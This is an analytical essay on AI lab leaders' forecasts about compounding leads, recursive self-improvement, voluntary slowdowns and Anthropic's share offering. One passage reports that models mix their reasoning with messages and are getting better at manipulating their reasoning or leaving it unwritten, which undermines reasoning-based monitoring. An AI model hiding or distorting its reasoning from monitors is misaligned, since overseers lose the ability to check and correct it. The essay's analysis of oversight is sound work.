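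The pause had no obvious effect on OpenAI's position. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September and was tied with Anthropic on Epoch's index in late October. This is weak evidence about longer pauses, since two weeks of progress adds only about 8% to capability if capability doubles every four months.

A more expensive precaution would have been to go back to a version of the model from before the attacks and discard the training since. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had instead kept training the same model, and called this "wildly irresponsible". Clark, who passed on the claim, works for a competitor and cautioned that he had no inside knowledge. If the claim is true, the incentive to race may have mattered more in the decision to keep training than in the decision to pause.

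### "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September, the day OpenAI published these figures, its chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for slowing down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results made him strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

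OpenAI depends heavily on reading its models' written reasoning to monitor them, and he worries that this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI tries not to train that reasoning directly, so that the models have no incentive to hide anything there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any down.

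Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs across the industry had to meet the same safety standards before developing more capable systems. Outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce these standards. He also wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary.

Yet he said OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improvement because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that he wasn't saying a great acceleration was the right choice for researchers as a whole, especially in the short term. This is the table's compounding case, described by someone inside a lab who thinks his company has to do something he doesn't want everyone to do.

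Pachocki saw defence as the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Powerful, aligned AI could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. Kahn called this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI.

The argument isn't quite circular, because careful developers who get a capability first can use the time for repairs, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. But it applies equally at every level of capability, so it provides no stopping point. It also supports using a lead for repairs, which doesn't by itself justify extending the lead. Pachocki seems aware of the danger, since he warned against letting defence become "an excuse for recklessness".

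### When the front-runner asks for a slowdown

Six days later, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab with access like an employee's, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed on its own to only the first. The second needed the whole industry, and it needed government support because some forms of coordination were legally difficult. Amodei thought even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

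Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, was harsher, writing that the word "frontier" here "functions like a moat". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking regulations that would slow its rivals. Anthropic denied this. Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage" lent the critics some support.

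The best reply is that a front-runner who believes its lead compounds has the most to lose from a joint stop. In the two-lab illustration, a leader that is 2 times ahead would be about 2.5 times ahead a year later if the gap compounds, and about 1.7 times ahead if spillovers narrow it. Freezing both labs for that year would keep the leader 2 times ahead, which is a smaller lead than it would have with compounding but a larger one than with spillovers. A critic who thinks rivals are about to catch up therefore has good reason to be suspicious of the offer, but one who thinks Anthropic is about to dominate the market should welcome it.

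The effect of a slowdown on the labs' relative positions also depends on its rules. A ban on all progress preserves everyone's position, while a limit on how capable any model may be lets followers catch up. Trent says that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours. They may not have thought the plan favoured Anthropic, or they may have noticed that expensive safety requirements would protect all the large labs from newcomers. Either way, Karpf's question about who should be in charge remains unanswered.

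### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering. Its risk factors section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Six of the nine safety risks, including recursive self-improvement, concern AI itself, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

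*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is almost the opposite of its 2023 pitch to investors, which predicted that the leaders would soon be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The difference may be partly due to the type of document, since companies write pitch decks to make investors hopeful and risk factors to protect themselves from lawsuits by disclosing what might go wrong. Still, the warning matches Pachocki's view of OpenAI. Both companies think they will fall behind unless they automate research, so each has a reason to keep going as long as the other does.

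The business results also suggest that a commercial lead can weaken quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered slow for the company and blamed partly on models that compared less well with OpenAI's. If a few months of weaker models can slow growth, Anthropic's customer base gives it little protection from competitors.

| Subject | What leaders said in public | What the prospectus told investors |
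|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | It must proceed "very carefully, if at all" (Amodei, September) | Closing the loop is the core plan (Mowshowitz's reading) |
| Slowing down | The industry must slow the pace of improvement (Amodei, September) | Beyond outside evaluators, only if the whole industry does it (Mowshowitz's reading) |
| Cost of safety | Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead (Amodei, November) | Plays down its willingness to pay real costs (Mowshowitz's reading) |

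The second row is consistent, because Amodei had also made every step after the first depend on others. The third row is harder to excuse, because the two audiences got different impressions of how much the company would sacrifice.

Anthropic's structure gives it more freedom to slow down than most companies have. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board, so outside investors couldn't force the company to race.

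Anthropic's computing bills might make a long pause hard to afford. Huxiu puts its computing commitments at more than $530 billion over the next 8 to 10 years, an average of $53 billion to $66 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year. If a pause stopped revenue from growing, computing could eventually take nearly all of it. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash, enough to cover those average payments for at least two years, so it could afford a short pause much more easily than a long one.

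### A speed limit on self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, Anthropic had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. Amodei now proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, only a month after the prospectus. The proposal is consistent with the prospectus if Anthropic means to automate research as far as the rules allow and wants the same rules for everyone, but an investor could fairly ask how much of AI research the company still expects to automate.

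A speed limit would directly target what makes a lead compound. If it worked, a lab that stopped alone would lose less, and labs would have less reason to race. But a lab that secretly broke the limit would be the only one whose lead was compounding, so labs would be more tempted to cheat than under ordinary competition. The evaluators inside the labs are therefore the most important part of the plan.

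They couldn't see into labs in China unless China agreed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that a domestic slowdown wouldn't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

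This means stopping first, the move with the largest loss in the table. But the table assumes equal competitors, and a country that is several months ahead can wait for a response for part of that time before its rival catches up. If leads compound, it would also give up the larger lead it would have built by continuing.

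## Whether the fast and the gradual statements contradict each other

The leaders who want limits on self-improvement also expect most of the world to change more slowly than AI does. Their gradual forecasts are mostly about jobs, sales and economic growth, and one lab could leave its rivals behind even if all of these changed slowly. But a few of the fast and gradual statements are about the same thing, and those are much harder to reconcile.

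### Growth, jobs and adoption

Amodei said in Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026) that AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year. At those rates, the economy would double every four to seven years. Only growth near 20% is fast enough for what Christiano called a slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles within four years.

Amodei described one exponential for what the models can do and a second, which lags the first, for their spread through the economy. He called the spread "fast, but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. But start-ups adopted its coding agent many months before large companies did, although it was as easy for large companies to set up. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, and executives have to explain to the managers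 below them why 3,000 developers should have it. Amodei guessed that trillions of dollars in revenue would arrive a year or two after the "country of geniuses". He said it could take five years, but doubted it would.

He worries more about jobs. In 2025 he warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years, and he stood by this at Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He admitted that this seemed inconsistent with his expectation that AI might be better than people at everything in a year or two. He attributed the difference to labour markets adapting, as they did when farm workers moved into factories and their descendants into offices. But he feared that AI would soon improve too quickly for people to keep adapting.

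Hassabis was calmer, and for roughly the next five years he expected the "normal evolution" that follows a breakthrough technology, in which some jobs disappear and new, perhaps more meaningful ones emerge. He thought internships and junior jobs might start to suffer in 2026, but that students who became very good with AI tools could more than make up for it. He said people would be in "uncharted territory" after AGI.

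Altman has changed his emphasis several times. In January 2024 he said that AGI would "change the world much less than we all think" and that it would change jobs less too, VentureBeat reported. He also predicted that people would "freak out for two weeks" and then go back to their lives. By February 2026 he expected AI to make "big categories of jobs" completely obsolete while barely affecting others, according to The Decoder. That August he told the podcaster David Senra that the economy had "so much inertia" and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", but he didn't say which of OpenAI's forecasts had been wrong. He was grateful for the delay, which he thought would make the transition smoother, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

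Altman sounded much more dramatic on a podcast released on 6 December. He said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and talked about nanobots and a space elevator, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Five months earlier, he had said that people were already in the singularity.

Sutskever has given no comparable figure for growth or jobs. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he said he thought very rapid economic growth was possible once AI could learn any job. But he said the world is big and much of it moves at its own speed. He also expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster.

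### The statements side by side

The table pairs each leader's strongest statement about a lead with his most gradual one. Amodei has two rows because he describes countries and companies differently.

| Leader | Strongest statement about a lead | Most gradual statement | Same subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, on countries | "A risk of a runaway advantage" (January 2026, essay for policymakers) | AI will spread "fast, but not infinitely fast" (February 2026, podcast) | No: AI research and the wider economy |
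| Amodei, on companies | "An advantage that's gradually growing" (February 2026, podcast) | "I don't think this field's going to be a monopoly" (same podcast) | Yes |
| Altman | An autocracy could do harm with "a decisive superintelligence lead" (February 2023, essay for the public) | AGI will "change the world much less than we all think" (January 2024, Davos) | No: the danger of a lead and the effects of AGI |
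| Hassabis | In a hard takeoff, a slight lead could become a chasm within days (June 2025, magazine interview) | "Normal evolution" of jobs for about five years (January 2026, Davos) | No: AI systems and employment |
| Sutskever | Musk could get "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (September 2017, private email) | Several powerful AIs "created roughly at the same time" (November 2025, podcast) | Mostly: how many people or companies would control such AI |

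Altman's and Hassabis's strongest statements are about what could happen, and neither man predicted it.

Sutskever's two statements differ the most, since the first assumes one AGI and the second assumes several. None of the explanations below reconciles them, and the simplest conclusion is that he changed his mind. Between the two statements, he had seen other companies match OpenAI's models within months. His new view is reasonable, but it also serves his interests, because he had founded a company that needs the race to stay open.

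### Fast research in a slow society

People most often reconcile the statements by supposing that AI research can speed up enormously while laws, habits and purchasing departments stay slow. This reconciles Hassabis's statements well. He expects AGI around 2030 and thinks labs may need AGI before they can fully close the self-improvement loop, so his calm forecast about jobs ends at about the time a lead might start to compound. He could be right about both ordinary job turnover until 2030 and a chasm in 2031.

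It also explains most of what Altman said in 2026. In February he said takeoff would be faster than he had thought, and in August he said the economy was changing more slowly than he had thought. By the summer, OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI, while most people were still buying from the same companies as before, so he had reason to revise both forecasts.

His 2024 remark is harder to explain this way, because it was about what AGI would do to the world. He may have been calm only about AGI and now be worried about superintelligence. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. But being calm about AGI makes sense only if superintelligence comes much later, and Altman now expects an early form of it by 2028. Even in 2024 he told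 the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected the road to AGI to be "a giant power struggle" (Fridman, *Transcript for Sam Altman*), and people don't usually fight that hard over something that will change the world less than expected.

Slow adoption creates a new problem for Amodei. He thinks large companies need many months to adopt even a product they want, and in June 2026 he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Armies and ministries, like large companies, have lawyers, security rules and old software. If they are as slow as he says, a country could have much better AI for a year or more before its military could make much use of it, and a rival could catch up in that time.

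Amodei's best answer is that some uses of AI need very little adoption. A small team with a model that could break into every computer system wouldn't have to retrain an army. But a drone force needs factories, and Amodei would "tack on another year or two" for robotics. His argument about a critical window is therefore much stronger for hacking than for most other kinds of military power.

Slow adoption also weakens the financial loop, in which a leading lab's revenue pays for more chips. If revenue lags capability by two years, a lab has to borrow or raise money to turn its lead into more chips sooner. The research loop doesn't have this delay, because a lab can start using a new model on its own work immediately.

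### Smooth growth and a fixed lag

Altman and Amodei both say that AI's progress is smooth but steep. In a July 2026 interview, Altman said that the singularity was a continuous exponential with no single tipping point, but that people were also in a decisive window in which the curve could go in very different directions. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports both remarks as one point. The two remarks are compatible if choices made now affect the growth rate. For example, an economy that grows at 10% a year is 2.6 times as large after ten years and one that grows at 20% is 6.2 times as large, though neither curve has a jump.

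However, progress can be smooth whether it benefits all the labs or mainly one. All the labs could be on the same steep curve a few weeks apart, or one could be on a steeper curve than the others. So a soft takeoff neither supports nor contradicts the claim that a lead reinforces itself. It does conflict with a chasm that opens within days, unless the curve becomes vastly steeper than it is now. That conflict is why Hassabis mentioned the chasm only as part of a hard takeoff.

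A fixed time lag better reconciles Amodei's statements about countries. Suppose China reaches every level of AI one year after the United States. If capability doubles every four months, American models are always 8 times as capable as Chinese ones. If both economies also follow the same path a year apart, growing at 10–20% a year, the American economy is only 10–20% larger than it would be on China's schedule. Amodei can therefore consistently tell Patel that "the other side is always catching up" and that a country could have a decisive advantage for a while.

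But a fixed lag isn't enough to support his claim of a "durable" or "runaway" advantage. That claim also requires either the chip shortage in China to last or the leader to do something irreversible during the year.

### A lead that matters between countries but not companies

The hardest statements to reconcile are Amodei's about countries and companies. He thinks the first country to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the others. But at Davos he was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could resolve a race between their companies, and he expects three or four firms to share the market.

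There are good reasons to treat the gap between American labs differently from the gap between the United States and China. American labs can buy the same chips and hire each other's staff, and they are subject to the same laws. In the two-lab model, a lead grows if the rate at which it reinforces itself, a, exceeds the rate at which spillovers close it, s. Suppose a is 0.8 a year everywhere, while s is 1.0 between American labs and 0.5 between the United States and China. The national gap then compounds while the gap between American labs shrinks, so the same mechanism can produce both a lasting national lead and a stable group of firms.

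This works only while a stays between the two spillover rates. If faster research raised a to 1.2, the gap between American labs would start to compound as well. The steps that would protect a national lead could have the same effect by lowering s. A lab that guards its methods against Chinese spies, checks its customers more carefully and keeps its best model internal also makes it harder for OpenAI or Google to learn from its work. Amodei could avoid this if American labs shared their methods with each other while keeping them from Chinese labs, but he has called for them to share only safety standards and limits.

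He may also mean that a company's lead is less dangerous, even if it grows. A company has no army, and its government can regulate it. But he told Patel he was sceptical that three or four companies with similar models would keep each other in check, because one AI might be able to do damage that the others couldn't prevent.

By the autumn Amodei had stopped relying on an understanding with Hassabis. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He asked for limits across the industry and later for laws. He seems to have changed his mind and no longer treats the race between American labs as easy to manage, which removes some of the tension between the statements. But this doesn't explain why there would still be three or four of these labs after one had automated its AI research.

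In November Amodei added that "being ahead also accelerates the field", while explaining why leading the industry is awkward for a company that cares about safety. If he is right, a leader also speeds up its rivals, and his prediction of three or four firms depends on that. The same effect is a reason to doubt that one country's lead would keep growing, unless export controls and better security prevent the leader from speeding up AI development in China.

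In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) says the national half of the argument is more asserted than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he doesn't see why the United States should expect to control it. Amodei would answer that a lead gives democracies time to make AI safe, which is a reason to want a lead but doesn't show that it would last.

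### Whether interest explains the difference

A more cynical explanation is that each statement suits its audience. Urgent statements help a lab raise money and argue for export controls. Calm ones reassure the public, and forecasts of several competitors reassure antitrust regulators.

Some of the record fits this explanation. Altman made his soothing remarks at Davos in January 2024, two months after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated him. In August 2026 he recalled having expected disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, which differs from what he said at Davos. He might have changed his mind in the ten months between GPT-4's release and Davos, but he might also have been more worried than he sounded. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes his 2025 essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform, starting with a title that makes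 superintelligence sound manageable.

Amodei said his lawyers never want him to say "monopoly", which shows that legal risk affects how Anthropic's leaders talk about competition, although he used the word anyway. In January 2025 he co-wrote *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* for The Wall Street Journal. It told the incoming administration that it could establish a "historic advantage" and called for strong export controls. He wrote his essay on DeepSeek the same month, and told Schneider he did so because people new to the subject had misunderstood DeepSeek's low costs.

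Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Its examples include an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Amodei gives a similar warning but wants more safety regulation. The warning is useful to people with very different aims, but we can't tell from that which of them believe it.

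Other evidence counts against the cynical explanation. Amodei made his fast and gradual forecasts in the same interview, where any investor or regulator could hear both. He gave Washington much the same date for powerful AI, 2027, as he has given everyone else. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, disagreed with parts of the January 2026 essay but found it "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements. Anthropic has acted on both forecasts. It gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue to keep its models out of China. It also bought fewer chips than Patel thought someone expecting such rapid progress should want, because Amodei wasn't sure how soon customers would pay.

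In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If that delayed all its progress by six weeks and capability doubled every four months, its rivals would gain about 27% on it. A chief executive who expected small leads between American firms to become permanent would consider that a serious loss. Amodei may have decided that safety justified the loss, or he may not think a lead of a few weeks matters much.

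The delay did not clearly hurt shareholders, though. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Anthropic also promised to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The rise in share price counts against the theory that urgency suits investors, because here they seemed to like caution, though one morning's trading is weak evidence about motives. If someone calls both urgency and caution self-serving, no statement could contradict their explanation.

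What the leaders said privately when they made their public statements would be better evidence. Amodei's prediction of three or four firms would look misleading if Anthropic's board papers from February 2026 forecast that it would leave OpenAI behind for good, and sincere if they forecast a close race. Such papers may eventually become public, as some of OpenAI's early emails already have through lawsuits. Researchers could also date every forecast and check whether the tone changes more after new models come out or before share sales, chip decisions and competition inquiries.

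### Changed minds and real uncertainty

The leaders also had honest reasons to change their forecasts. Between 2023 and 2026, AI became much more useful for research, while the disruption Altman had expected after GPT-4 didn't arrive. This was good reason to become more confident about fast research and less confident about fast adoption. Altman's career might also make him doubt that leads last. He said in July 2026 that Google should have won the AI race given its head start, and that OpenAI should not have survived 2019 and 2020.

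Uncertainty can also sound like inconsistency. Amodei told Patel that he was about 90% sure of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, but that one to three years was closer to a 50/50 hunch. Those numbers imply roughly a 40% chance that it takes between three and ten years and a 10% chance that it takes longer. Someone with that view can sincerely warn a government that it may happen within three years and still refuse to risk his company on it happening that soon.

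Altman's uncertainty shows most clearly in how he ranks the dangers. In August he named two, losing control of AI and power becoming too concentrated in one company, model or person. In December he wasn't very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. He said that limits on its speed and extent seemed more important than a rule giving everybody access to new models before the labs use them for automated research. That rule would directly reduce a leader's private advantage. His remarks don't make clear whether he put it second because he thinks no lab will pull far ahead, because he expects speed limits to prevent that anyway, or because losing control worries him more.
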